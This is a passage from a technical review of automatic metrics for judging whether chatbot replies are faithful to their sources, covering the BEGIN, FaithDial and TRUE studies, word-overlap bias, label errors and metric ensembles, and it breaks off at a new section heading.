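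Cattan and colleagues showed people 37 pairs of news summaries and asked which summary in each pair was more consistent with its article. Differences in the scores from the researchers' own method had a correlation of 0.73 with these preferences, compared with 0.20 for question-based scoring. That method had used people to judge the individual question-answer pairs behind each score, and the correlation was only 0.54 when GPT-4o judged them instead. On 16 pairs of biographies, question-based scoring had the higher correlation, at 0.81 against 0.71, but 16 pairs are too few to show which method is better.

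The question format itself helped the checking model. When Cattan and colleagues turned the pairs into ordinary sentences, such as "John ate something" for "Who ate something? John", a 9-billion-parameter model's balanced accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.7% on the news summaries, and by three to four points on biographies and on answers from search engines. They suggest that the question word and the separate answer make it clearer what the model has to check.

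## What did the BEGIN benchmark find the metrics to be measuring?

For the BEGIN benchmark, Dziri and colleagues tested eight metrics, including ones based on word overlap, entailment models and question answering, on replies that people had already labelled. They concluded that the metrics rely on spurious correlations, which are links that happen to hold in the data but aren't what the metrics are meant to measure. For example, faithful replies may contain more copied words. A metric that rewards copying will often be right about chatbots that copy, but it can fail when a chatbot rephrases its source.

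### How BEGIN was built

Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-2, T5, DoHA and CTRL on each of three datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat. DoHA adapts BART to handle the source and the conversation separately. CTRL is a language model trained with markers that steer it towards an impersonal voice, the source's wording and content that the source entails. The four models produced 12,288 replies in total.

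Three annotators labelled each reply after seeing the source and one previous turn of the conversation. The alpha of 0.7 implies that two annotators chose the same label for roughly 87% of replies, given how common each label is.

| Label | Meaning | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully attributable | The source supports everything in the reply | 23.5% |
| Generic | The reply conveys no specific information | 6.4% |
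| Not attributable | The source doesn't support at least one part | 70.1% |

The first version of BEGIN, from 2021, was smaller and had five labels, including separate ones for contradictions, unsupported additions and off-topic replies. Dziri and colleagues merged these three after their pilot. Suppose the source says New York's boroughs became a single city in 1898, and the reply says the mayor forced them to merge in 1920. The date contradicts the source, but the mayor is an addition, so a reader could defend either label. Results on the two versions aren't comparable, and some later papers cite BEGIN without making clear which one they used.

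The models behind the 70.1% figure had learned from people who also strayed from their sources. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) breaks down the human replies in the three datasets. "Partial" means that a reply mixes supported and unsupported content.

| Human replies in | Faithful | Faithful but unhelpful | Partial hallucination | Full hallucination | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
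| Wizard of Wikipedia | 24.1% | 8.5% | 42.3% | 19.7% | 5.3% |
| CMU-DoG | 16.2% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 61.4% | 13.2% |
| Topical-Chat | 22.9% | 0.5% | 17.1% | 46.8% | 12.7% |

In Wizard of Wikipedia, about two thirds of the hallucinated replies were only partly hallucinated. A typical one repeats a fact from the source and adds a personal story. BEGIN gives such a reply the same label as one that ignores the source, but a metric that counts shared words will score it much higher.

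### Generic replies score like invented ones

The eight metrics included word overlap, Q², and similarity scores such as BERTScore. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each text into lists of numbers that reflect meaning, then measures how close the lists are. Unlike word overlap, it can give credit for a synonym.

On average, the overlap scores, the similarity scores and Q² were higher for fully attributable replies than for the rest, but none of them separated generic replies from unattributable ones. For example, "I'm not sure about that" and an invented story about a coffee farm in Peru both share hardly any words with a source about coffee.

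A developer who uses such a score to choose between chatbots could be misled, because a chatbot that says it doesn't know when its source has no answer could score as badly as one that makes something up. The developer could address this by identifying generic replies separately and reporting their share alongside the score.

### Why 46% is low, and partly unfair

Entailment classifiers output a label instead of a score, so Dziri and colleagues compared the classifiers' labels with the annotators'. No classifier scored above 46% on macro-averaged F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels. This average gives the rare generic replies as much weight as the common unattributable ones.

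A program that answers "not attributable" every time provides a useful comparison. It would be right about 70.1% of the replies. For that label, its precision is 0.701 and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1) = 0.824

Its F1 is 0 for the other two labels, which it never uses, so its macro average is 0.824 / 3 = 27.5%. A program that guessed at random, using each label as often as the annotators did, would get about 33%. The best classifier was therefore only slightly better than guessing.

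Some of the shortfall comes from converting entailment labels into BEGIN's labels. Dziri and colleagues treated "neutral" as "generic", but most invented facts are neutral too.

Suppose, for illustration, that 24 of 100 replies are attributable, 6 are generic and 70 are unattributable, and that only 10 of those 70 contradict the source. Even an entailment model that never made a mistake would label 66 replies neutral: the 6 generic ones and 60 of the 70 unattributable ones.

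| BEGIN label | Replies given this label | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully attributable | 24 | 24 | 1.00 |
| Generic | 66 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Not attributable | 10 | 10 | 0.25 |

The macro average is 47%, about the same as the best real result, although the model found every attributable reply and accepted no others. The real classifiers did make mistakes, but a macro F1 below 46% doesn't show how well they would do at the simpler task of separating faithful replies from the rest.

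### Training on altered sources

Dziri and colleagues built a training set called BEGIN-Adversarial to improve classifiers by training them on replies that look faithful but aren't. To make the unattributable examples, they replaced verbs or names in a source to change its meaning, then had a language model write a reply from the altered text.

For example, if a source says that a singer was raised in Compton, the altered version might say Oakland. A reply written from the altered version will probably mention Oakland, which the original source doesn't support. The reply will still share most of its words with the original source, so a classifier can't learn to recognise faithfulness from word overlap alone.

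The method saves work because no one has to label the replies by hand. But the labels can be wrong if the language model leaves out the altered detail and uses only the unchanged parts of the source. Swapped verbs and names are also only one kind of error. Models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia often invent personal experiences, which replacing words in an encyclopedia sentence rarely produces.

Even with this training data, no classifier passed 46%.

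### A critic trained on corrected conversations

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues created FaithDial by correcting part of Wizard of Wikipedia. Crowdworkers rewrote 84.7% of the wizards' replies, 21,447 in all, to remove anything the source didn't support. They had to paraphrase the source instead of copying it, and to admit ignorance when it didn't contain an answer. In one conversation, the apprentice asked if the wizard surfed, and the original wizard claimed to love it. In the corrected version, the wizard says that it is a virtual bot and can't surf, then shares the source's information about surfers. Other workers checked 500 edited replies and judged 94.4% to be faithful.

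The researchers also used the corrections to train a classifier, which they call a critic, to label replies "faithful" or "hallucinated". They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on 14,000 original replies that workers had marked as hallucinated and 20,000 faithful ones, some original and some rewritten. They compared the critic on BEGIN with classifiers that used the same language model but different training data. None of the classifiers had trained on BEGIN.

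| Training data | Accuracy on BEGIN |
|---|---|
| FaithDial | 71.6% |
| MNLI, a general entailment dataset | 61.1% |
| Dialogue NLI | 59.8% |
| DECODE | 58.8% |

The abstract of the published version of *FaithDial* reports a gain of "12.8 F1" on BEGIN, but this figure is a difference in accuracy, between 71.6 for FaithDial and 58.8 for the weakest of its three rivals. The gain over MNLI, the strongest rival, is 10.5 points. The abstract of the first version, from April 2022, gave the gain as 21.1, although its table contained the same four accuracies and no two of them differ by that much.

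It is also unclear how good 71.6% is. In the final version of BEGIN, rejecting every reply would be right 70.1% of the time if generic replies counted as faithful, and 76.5% if they counted as hallucinated. But the accuracies were already in the April version, two months before the last revision of the BEGIN paper, so the critic was probably tested on the early BEGIN, which had a different mix of labels. Either way, the 71.6% can't be compared with the 46% for entailment classifiers, because the statistic, the number of labels and probably the replies were different.

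The critic itself may have learned a spurious correlation. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues used it to score several chatbots on the FaithDial test conversations, and had people judge 200 replies from each. The critic roughly agreed with people on a T5 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, flagging 46.5% of replies where people found hallucinations in 55.8%. When T5 was trained on FaithDial instead, the critic flagged only 4.3%, but people found hallucinations in 23.2%. For the most faithful model, the figures were 1.4% and 19.9%. Sampling error on 200 replies is about three percentage points, far too small to explain gaps of nearly 20 points.

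A likely reason is that the critic responds to style. All of its hallucinated examples came from the original wizards, while many of its faithful ones came from the workers who rewrote them. The rewritten replies have a distinctive style, with phrases such as "I'm a bot" and "did you know that". A chatbot trained on FaithDial learns this style, so the critic may classify its replies as faithful whether or not the source supports them. The critic ranked FaithDial-trained models above the others, as people did, but its percentages can't be read as hallucination rates.

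### Copied words against supported facts

To find out what affects the scores, Dziri and colleagues divided both the attributable and the unattributable replies into copies and paraphrases, based on how much of the source's wording they used. A score that measures support should be high for attributable replies and low for unattributable ones, however they are worded.

Unattributable replies that copied from the source had a higher average than attributable replies that paraphrased it, on every overlap and similarity score and on Q². Among the paraphrased replies, only Q² gave attributable ones higher scores than unattributable ones.

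*FaithDial* includes two replies to the same message that show the reversal. The user designs video games and asks whether the other speaker plays any. The source defines game design as an art with several purposes, including entertainment and education. Both replies come from versions of CTRL, one trained on Wizard of Wikipedia and the other on FaithDial.

The first model said it had always wanted to be an artist, called the subject a fun hobby, and then copied 16 consecutive words from the definition. The second said it was a bot and didn't play video games, and restated the definition a little clumsily. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues label the first reply a partial hallucination and the second faithful.

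They measure copying with a score called density, which is roughly the average length of the copied passages. If the copied passages have lengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and the reply has |r| words, then

density = (f₁² + f₂² + …) / |r|

Squaring the lengths gives more weight to long passages, so 16 words in a row count for much more than 16 scattered matches.

| Reply | Label | Longest copied passage | Density | Knowledge F1 |
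|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to be an artist | Partial hallucination | 16 words | 7.6 | 0.59 |
| Is a bot | Faithful | 4 words | 1.0 | 0.43 |

It may seem odd that these scores were higher for attributable replies overall if they mostly track copying. The two findings fit together if attributable replies copy more often. Suppose a metric gives 0.8 to any reply that copies and 0.3 to any that paraphrases, without regard to support. If 80% of attributable replies copy, and 30% of unattributable ones do, the average scores are

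attributable: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

unattributable: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45

This metric can't distinguish a supported statement from an unsupported one, yet its ROC AUC, counting ties as half, is a respectable 75%. If a new chatbot copied equally often in supported and unsupported replies, the ROC AUC would fall to 50%. Frequent copying may also be why plain word overlap did well on the early version of BEGIN.

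Similarity scores were supposed to handle rewording better than word counts, so their failure among the paraphrases is more surprising. They probably fail because texts about the same subject are similar in meaning even when one contains an invented fact. For example, a sentence about a singer's childhood in Oakland is very close in meaning to one about a childhood in Compton.

Q² has an advantage here because it compares specific answers instead of whole texts, but on average it still scored unfaithful replies that reuse the source's words above faithful paraphrases. Its questions repeat the reply's phrasing, which is easier to match to the source when the reply borrows the source's words.

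Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*. They studied metrics that score summaries and dialogue without a human-written answer for comparison, and found evidence that these metrics may rely on word overlap, length, and perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model). The metrics made many errors when ranking the most advanced summarization systems of the time, which rephrased heavily. The researchers reduced these errors by designing metrics to avoid the spurious features, so the problem isn't inherent in automatic scoring.

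### When copying decides which chatbot wins

BEGIN's copying test covers groups of replies, but the results in *FaithDial* suggest that the same bias can also change the ranking of whole chatbots. The models in the table are all versions of T5 that differ in training method and training data. "Loss truncation" skips training examples that the model predicts very poorly, on the theory that many are hallucinated. "InfoNCE" trains a model to tell faithful replies from hallucinated ones. Knowledge F1 and Q² cover the whole test set, and the human judgements cover 200 replies per model.

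| Model | Training data | Hallucinated, according to people | Knowledge F1 | Q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Wizard of Wikipedia | 55.8% | 61.7 | 75.2 |
| T5 with CTRL | Wizard of Wikipedia | 44.2% | 65.2 | 76.2 |
| T5 with loss truncation | Wizard of Wikipedia | 42.5% | 65.0 | 79.4 |
| T5 with loss truncation | FaithDial | 24.2% | 59.1 | 80.2 |
| T5 | FaithDial | 23.2% | 59.2 | 79.5 |
| T5 | Both, FaithDial last | 20.9% | 57.5 | 80.1 |
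| T5 with CTRL | FaithDial | 20.8% | 62.2 | 81.5 |
| T5 with InfoNCE | FaithDial | 19.9% | 55.8 | 80.9 |

The model with the fewest hallucinations has the lowest Knowledge F1. Pairing each of the three models trained only on Wizard of Wikipedia with each of the five trained on FaithDial gives 15 pairs. People found fewer hallucinations in the FaithDial model in every pair. That model scored better on Knowledge F1 in only one pair, but it scored better on Q² in all 15, though once by just 0.1 points.

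Knowledge F1 had worked much better on Shuster and colleagues' models, which probably all copied to a similar degree. The FaithDial workers were instructed to paraphrase, and automatic checks stopped them from copying. A model trained on their data therefore becomes more faithful but copies less, so its Knowledge F1 falls even though its faithfulness has improved. A developer who relied on Knowledge F1 would have rejected the training data that cut hallucinations by more than half.

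Q² ranked these chatbots well even though it handles copying badly on single replies. However, its scores fell within a narrow range. Between the first and last rows, the hallucination rate fell by almost 36 percentage points, while Q² rose by less than six. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues suggest that Q² may not be robust to partial hallucinations, which would explain why models that mix copied facts with invented ones scored fairly high.

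### Longer sources

Dziri and colleagues also found that the metrics did substantially worse when the source was longer. The cause differs by metric. Every short reply has low word overlap with a long text, which makes good replies harder to separate from bad ones. A long source also contains more common words that match by accident. Most entailment models were trained on pairs of single sentences, so the long passages in Topical-Chat are unlike their training data. For Q², a longer text gives the answering model more places to find a wrong answer.

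In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues tested T5 models on three datasets and again had people judge 200 replies from each model. The scores show how much the results depend on the dataset.

| Tested on | Trained on | Hallucinated, according to people | Knowledge F1 | Q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0% | 59.6 | 72.1 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | FaithDial | 24.2% | 57.4 | 79.7 |
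| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 1.9 | 49.2 |
| CMU-DoG | FaithDial | 48.4% | 17.1 | 57.3 |
| Topical-Chat | Topical-Chat | 71.4% | 6.6 | 53.2 |
| Topical-Chat | FaithDial | 41.0% | 12.5 | 67.1 |

People found almost the same hallucination rate in the first and fourth rows. But Knowledge F1 is 59.6 with the short sources of Wizard of Wikipedia and 17.1 with the long ones of CMU-DoG. Q² is also about 15 points lower on CMU-DoG. These scores make the second chatbot look much less faithful than the first. Within each dataset, Q² is still higher for the more faithful model, so it remains useful for comparing chatbots that work from the same sources.

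Length may not be the whole explanation. The conversations with long sources are also about different topics, such as films or current affairs, and a higher share of their replies ignore the source altogether. Because the short and long sources come from different datasets, comparing them can't separate these effects.

For a chatbot that searches a company's files, the result is more worrying than the averages suggest, because such systems often give the model several pages of text. BEGIN's sources are much shorter, so the benchmark doesn't show how much worse the older metrics would perform on text of that length.

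### Old chatbots, short context and strict labels

All of BEGIN's replies come from models that are tiny by current standards, and their mistakes may not be representative of those that current models make. GPT-2 could make statements unrelated to the source. A current model is more likely to report most of a passage correctly and get a qualification wrong, and BEGIN provides little evidence of how well a metric detects that. The copying result may matter more now, however. If newer chatbots rephrase more freely than models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, then faithful paraphrases, which the metrics handled worst, make up more of the replies to be scored.

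The annotators saw only one previous turn. That is enough to judge a reply to a direct question, but a reply may use a pronoun for someone mentioned three turns earlier or depend on something the user said at the start. In those cases, the annotators lacked information that the chatbot had. The short context also means that few of BEGIN's labels depend on the conversation, so the benchmark penalizes metrics less for ignoring it.

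BEGIN's treatment of opinions affects the results more directly. In one *FaithDial* conversation, a model said that green is nice and "brings joy and excitement", then correctly repeated from the source that people had associated the colour with merchants and the gentry. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues label this a partial hallucination, and BEGIN's rules would class it as unattributable. The rules that Honovich and colleagues used to develop Q² would count it as faithful, because the only unsupported part is an opinion.

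A reply like that is also typical of the unattributable replies that copy from their source. Some of the high scores that BEGIN counts against the metrics may therefore go to replies whose factual content is fully supported. This objection is strongest for Q², which is designed to leave personal statements out of its score. It is weaker for word overlap and similarity, which cannot recognise an opinion and would score a copied sentence with an invented date just as highly. Measuring how much of the effect is due to opinions would require relabelling the copying replies to separate those with a false or invented fact from those that only add a personal remark.

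## How well do the metrics agree with people and with each other?

How much harm the metrics' bias towards copied wording does depends on whether people use them to rank chatbots or to judge single replies.

### Ranking five simulated chatbots

Honovich and colleagues tested whether Q² could rank chatbots by faithfulness. They had labelled replies from only two chatbots, so they simulated five, with unfaithful replies 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of the time. For each simulated chatbot, they drew 350 points at random, with repeats, from the 244 points in the conversations where one real chatbot's reply was faithful and the other's wasn't, and used the unfaithful reply at the set rate. They averaged each metric's scores over the 350 replies and compared the resulting ranking with the true one, using Spearman correlation. They repeated this 1,000 times.

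| Metric | Average correlation | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q² | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Q² with word F1 in place of entailment | 0.97 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Entailment model alone | 0.92 | 0.67 to 1 |
| Word overlap | 0.88 | 0.50 to 1 |
| BERTScore | 0.85 | 0.40 to 1 |
| BLEU | 0.31 | −0.70 to 1 |

These correlations sound more impressive than they are. For n systems without ties, the Spearman correlation is

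ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places between a system's true rank and the rank the metric gives it. With five systems, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/20. If a metric swaps two neighbours, each is one place off, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is still 0.9. Q² would average 0.98 if it made one such swap in every five runs. Word overlap's 0.88 is slightly worse than one swap in every run.

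Averaging over 350 replies also cancels out many mistakes. Word overlap averaged 0.43 for dodecaDialogue's faithful replies and 0.30 for its unfaithful ones. Many individual replies don't fit this pattern, but with enough replies, any metric with such a gap will rank the five simulated chatbots correctly. On single replies from the same dataset, *TRUE* reports a ROC AUC of only 65.9% for word overlap.

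The five simulated chatbots also share a style, because all their replies come from the same pool, and differ only in how many replies are unfaithful. Real chatbots also differ in how much they copy, which is why Knowledge F1 ranked the FaithDial models so badly. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites Godbole and Jia (2025), who found that fact-checking metrics often misjudge whole systems.

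BLEU, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, shows how an average can mislead. The label counts imply that dodecaDialogue wrote 166 of the 244 faithful replies in the pool and MemNet wrote 166 of the 244 unfaithful ones. MemNet copied more, so even its unfaithful replies had a higher BLEU score (7.5) than dodecaDialogue's faithful ones (5.1). BLEU therefore partly measured which chatbot had written the reply. On single replies, however, *TRUE* found BLEU almost as good as word overlap, with a ROC AUC of 64.3%. ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a few very high scores for long copied passages can't dominate it as they can an average.

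### Eleven datasets with one kind of label

*TRUE* compares 12 metrics on individual texts from 11 existing datasets. Five datasets contain summaries, three dialogue, two claims for fact-checking, and one, PAWS, pairs of similar sentences. The researchers reduced every labelling scheme to two classes, consistent and inconsistent. For DialFact, they dropped the personal replies and counted both "refuted" and "not enough information" as inconsistent. They used the early version of BEGIN, in which annotators labelled each sentence of a reply separately.

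The entailment model and the rebuilt version of Q² both used T5 models with 11 billion parameters, far larger than those in the original Q². The ensemble score is the plain average of the scores from the entailment model, SummaC and Q². The last column leaves out the two fact-checking datasets because SummaC's training data overlapped with them.

| Metric | Early BEGIN | Q² dataset | DialFact | PAWS | Average of nine datasets |
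|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap F1 | 86.4 | 65.9 | 72.3 | 51.1 | 63.8 |
| BERTScore | 87.9 | 70.0 | 64.2 | 77.5 | 71.4 |
| Entailment model | 82.6 | 72.7 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 81.5 |
| SummaC | 82.0 | 77.4 | 84.1 | 88.2 | 81.4 |
| Q² | 79.7 | 80.9 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 80.7 |
| Ensemble | 86.2 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 86.0 |

On average, metrics based on entailment and question answering perform about equally well, and both do much better than word overlap and BERTScore. But the rankings vary widely across the dialogue datasets. On early BEGIN, BERTScore is the best metric and Q² is the worst. On the other two, DialFact and the Q² dataset, Q² is the best single metric by a statistically significant margin, and BERTScore is the worst in the table on DialFact. Some of Q²'s lead on its own dataset may be due to the same people designing the metric and writing the labels, but that can't explain its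 lead on DialFact.

Size mattered too. Replacing the 11-billion-parameter entailment model with a smaller T5 lowered its average ROC AUC from 81.5% to 76.8%.

### Why word overlap wins on one dataset and fails on another

The researchers behind *TRUE* measured how many words the texts in each dataset share with their sources. The table shows the average word-overlap F1.

| Dataset | Faithful texts | Unfaithful texts |
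|---|---|---|
| Early BEGIN | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Q² dataset | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| DialFact | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| PAWS | 0.938 | 0.934 |

In early BEGIN, the faithful texts share far more words with their sources than the unfaithful ones, so counting shared words is enough to separate most of them. The unfaithful class also includes off-topic and generic replies, which tend to share few words with the source. Honovich and colleagues picked unfaithful replies that were clear and coherent, so most of those in the Q² dataset are probably on topic. Word overlap scores 20 points lower on that dataset than on early BEGIN.

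PAWS was designed so that counting shared words would fail. In one pair, the first sentence says Tommy Lee produced some tracks and Michael Beinhorn played the drums, and the second swaps the two names. The words are nearly identical, so word overlap does no better than chance. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, scores 82.2% on PAWS but only 66.8% on the Q² dataset, so word order is not the main difficulty in Q².

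PAWS labels whether two sentences mean the same thing, and it does not contain dialogue. But a chatbot can also change the meaning of its source by swapping two names, and a developer who had tested word overlap only on early BEGIN would not have seen that the metric can miss this mistake.

### What an ensemble adds

Averaging three metrics raised the average ROC AUC by 4.5 points over the best single metric. This can only happen if the metrics make partly different mistakes. Suppose that three metrics are each right about 75% of texts. If they always fail on the same texts, combining them gains nothing. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right

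0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84%

of the time. In *TRUE*, the three metrics had average accuracies of 74.7% to 75.7%, and the ensemble had 79.2%. This is about halfway between the two extremes, so the metrics share many mistakes but not all.

The researchers also tried the metrics in pairs:

| Pair | Early BEGIN | Q² dataset | DialFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model and SummaC | 82.1 | 76.9 | 84.5 |
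| Entailment model and Q² | 85.7 | 83.0 | 89.4 |
| SummaC and Q² | 85.7 | 83.9 | 90.2 |

SummaC is built on an entailment model, and combining it with the other entailment model gained almost nothing on dialogue. Combining either one with Q² scored at least three points higher than each metric alone on early BEGIN and DialFact, and two to three points higher than Q² alone on the Q² dataset. For dialogue, combining two different kinds of metric therefore helps more than combining two of the same kind. On the Q² dataset, SummaC and Q² together scored slightly higher than all three metrics combined.

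In 25,761 cases, the ensemble was right although at least one of the three metrics was wrong. Only one metric was wrong in 85.2% of these cases. The researchers read 100 of them and found that a single metric had failed by a small margin in 47 and by a large margin in 36. Averaging the scores therefore corrects some large errors as well as borderline ones. These figures may apply less well to dialogue, since more than three quarters of the texts in *TRUE* are fact-checking claims.

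### Wrong labels in the test sets

A metric can also lose points for a correct classification when the human label is wrong. *TRUE* reviewed 80 texts that all three of the best metrics had misclassified and judged 35 of the labels wrong. It judged 27 labels wrong among 100 texts that only one or two of the three metrics had classified correctly, and 10 among 100 texts picked at random.

Wrong labels thus account for nearly half of the mistakes all three metrics shared. They also limit the score any metric can reach. If 10% of labels are wrong, a metric that is always right will appear to be 90% accurate, and one that is right 85% of the time will appear to be about 78% accurate (0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10).

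Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked four of the datasets more closely, using 160 texts from each. They had four large language models label every text with four different prompts and averaged the results. Where this average differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the text without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreements.

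| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Researchers found the label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The dialogue dataset had the most labeling errors. In one case, the source called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text was "She is the nominee in 2016." The researchers changed the label from "inconsistent" to "consistent".

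Some of the changed labels were debatable rather than plainly wrong. Before their discussion, the two researchers agreed on only 75.7% of the texts they judged (kappa 0.49), so many of these texts were hard to judge. But they never looked at texts where the models agreed with the original label, and some of those labels are probably wrong too.

The corrections changed the ranking of nine models that Nahum and colleagues tested on all four datasets together. GPT-4's ROC AUC rose from 81% to 93%, moving it from third place to first. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, fell from 84% to 80% and from second place to eighth. It had been trained on other texts from the same datasets with their original labels, so it had probably learned to repeat some of the annotators' mistakes.

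This correction method favours large language models. A label could change only if the four models disagreed with it, so every change turned an apparent mistake of theirs into a correct answer. GPT-4 was one of the four, but GPT-4o was not, and its score still rose from 81% to 91%. The gains therefore aren't just a product of the method, unless the two models make very similar mistakes.

The errors also cast doubt on the success of word overlap on early BEGIN. In the sample of 160 texts, 62 were labelled "consistent" and 98 "inconsistent", and 34 of these labels were wrong. A classifier that always gave the corrected label would have a ROC AUC of at most 83% against the original labels. It would reach 83% if all 34 errors were faithful texts labelled "inconsistent". Then 35% of the "inconsistent" texts would tie with the "consistent" ones, and each tie counts as half, which gives 1 − 0.35/2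 = 83%.

BERTScore reached 87.9% and word overlap 86.4% on the full dataset. Both exceed this limit, possibly because the original annotators tended to miss that a reply was supported when its wording differed from the source. If so, metrics that reward similar wording would make the same mistakes. This explanation is tentative because the sample is small. If the true error rate is 15.8%, the lower bound that Nahum and colleagues give for the whole dataset, the limit rises to about 87%.

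Results from newer checkers fit the same explanation. The checker in *Provenance* (2024) has about 300 million parameters. Its ROC AUC is 92% on DialFact and 86% on the Q² dataset, higher than every individual metric in *TRUE*, but only 80% on early BEGIN. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Granite Guardian* does better on the first two datasets and reaches 78.1% on early BEGIN. Both checkers score well below a simple word count on early BEGIN, but this one dataset doesn't show that they are worse at detecting unfaithful replies.

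### Opinions, small errors and long sources

Many of the metrics' apparent mistakes were real. *TRUE* examined 180 misclassified texts and found that 21 contained a subtle error. In one example, the chatbot called "philately" a French word, but according to the source it is the English version of a French word coined by Georges Herpin. The three best metrics all misclassified this reply.

Personal statements caused the opposite mistake in 10 of the 62 dialogue replies among the 180. One reply correctly reported that cognitive behavioural therapy and more exercise could help in some cases, then added, "so I'm going to try that for now". SummaC and the entailment model both rejected it. The researchers suggest removing such statements automatically before scoring the rest, though Gupta and colleagues had little success with a similar step on DialFact.

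All three metrics also did moderately worse when the source was longer than about 200 tokens (roughly, words), though the entailment model and Q² still had a ROC AUC above 82.5% on sources of more than 500 tokens. Sources in the three dialogue datasets average 23 to 26 tokens, and the longest has 174, so the decline comes from text other than dialogue, mainly news articles with their summaries. It agrees with what Dziri and colleagues found for the longer sources in BEGIN, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a metric would lose on a long conversation with long documents.

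### Agreement that comes from rejecting everything

Kulkarni and colleagues compared metrics with people and with each other. They used the final version of BEGIN, without its generic replies, and 10,000 dialogue replies from HaluEval, half of which were hallucinated. The table gives weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two labels and gives more weight to the more common label. The critic is the classifier trained on FaithDial. BERTScore here compares the reply with the source.

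| Metric | BEGIN, CMU-DoG | BEGIN, Topical-Chat | BEGIN, Wizard of Wikipedia | HaluEval dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Q² | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Ensemble | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

BERTScore reached 0.75 on BEGIN while labelling nearly every reply as hallucinated. Those labels were usually correct for CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, where more than 80% of replies were hallucinated. The BERTScore row is therefore a useful baseline for the other BEGIN scores. The critic is hardly better than this baseline on CMU-DoG or Topical-Chat, but much better on Wizard of Wikipedia, the source of its training conversations. On HaluEval, the critic did no better than guessing.

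Q² looks worse than the baseline mainly because of its threshold. A threshold high enough to reject every reply would have given it 0.75 on CMU-DoG as well. When Kulkarni and colleagues compared scores without applying a threshold, Q² separated faithful from hallucinated replies better than BERTScore did on all three parts of BEGIN.

Metrics can also seem to agree because they reject almost everything. On CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, BERTScore and a consistency classifier from the UniEval set of metrics were right about the same replies more than 80% of the time, because both rejected nearly every reply. Kulkarni and colleagues call this apparent agreement a "mirage". When they compared the scores themselves, most pairs of metrics had weak correlations or none, and Wizard of Wikipedia was the only dataset with much agreement.

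Weak correlation between metrics can be useful. Averaging improved results in *TRUE* because the metrics there made different mistakes. But averaging helps only if each metric is better than chance, and some of these weren't. Weak correlation also means that a conclusion about chatbots can depend on the metric. In the same study, Gemma models often declined to answer, and their BERTScore was low because a refusal doesn't resemble the reference text. The critic and an LLM judge gave them higher scores because a refusal makes no false claim.

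### Combining metrics since 2025

The ensemble in the table combines scores from BERTScore, Q², the critic, the UniEval classifier and an LLM judge. It was the best of the four methods on Wizard of Wikipedia and the worst on HaluEval dialogue, where it did worse than BERTScore or Q² alone. Kulkarni and colleagues combined the scores with a form of factor analysis, which looks for patterns the scores share and doesn't use human labels. If several metrics share a bias, the combined score may end up measuring that bias. *TRUE* uses a plain average instead, which did not do much worse than its best component on any dialogue dataset.

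Another option is to learn the weights from human judgements. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, trained a model to combine word overlap, BERTScore, exact matching, an LLM judge and a comparison of graphs of the facts in each text. For questions about a conversation between several speakers, the best single metric had a correlation of 0.461 with human ratings, and the combination had 0.507. For long answers to general questions, the best single metric had 0.659 and the combination had 0.795.

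The gain on conversations may not be real. Malin and colleagues had only 100 human judgements for that task, which gives a correlation of this size a standard error of about 0.08, and they tested the combination on only some of those judgements. Their raters also compared each answer with a reference answer, so the ratings measure correctness, which is related to faithfulness but distinct from it.

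*HALT-RAG* (2025) combines several entailment models and abstains when its confidence is low, so that a person could check the doubtful replies. It separates good answers from hallucinated ones almost perfectly in question answering, but this result may not carry over to conversation. Faujdar and Kadvani point out that most earlier work on HaluEval reported results only for its question-answering part.

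Performance can change a lot even between parts of one benchmark. *General Decision Models* (2026) tests eight models on 200 items from each of two parts of HaluEval, dialogue and general requests. On dialogue, accuracy ranged from 64% for the smallest model in the "kev" family to 92% for Jev. On general requests, the same small model scored 78.5% and Jev scored 71%. With 200 items per part, chance could explain Jev's 7.5-point deficit on general requests, but not its 28-point lead on dialogue. Jev's 92% may also partly reflect the way ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's unfaithful replies.

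## Can a language model judge faithfulness, reply by reply and over a conversation?

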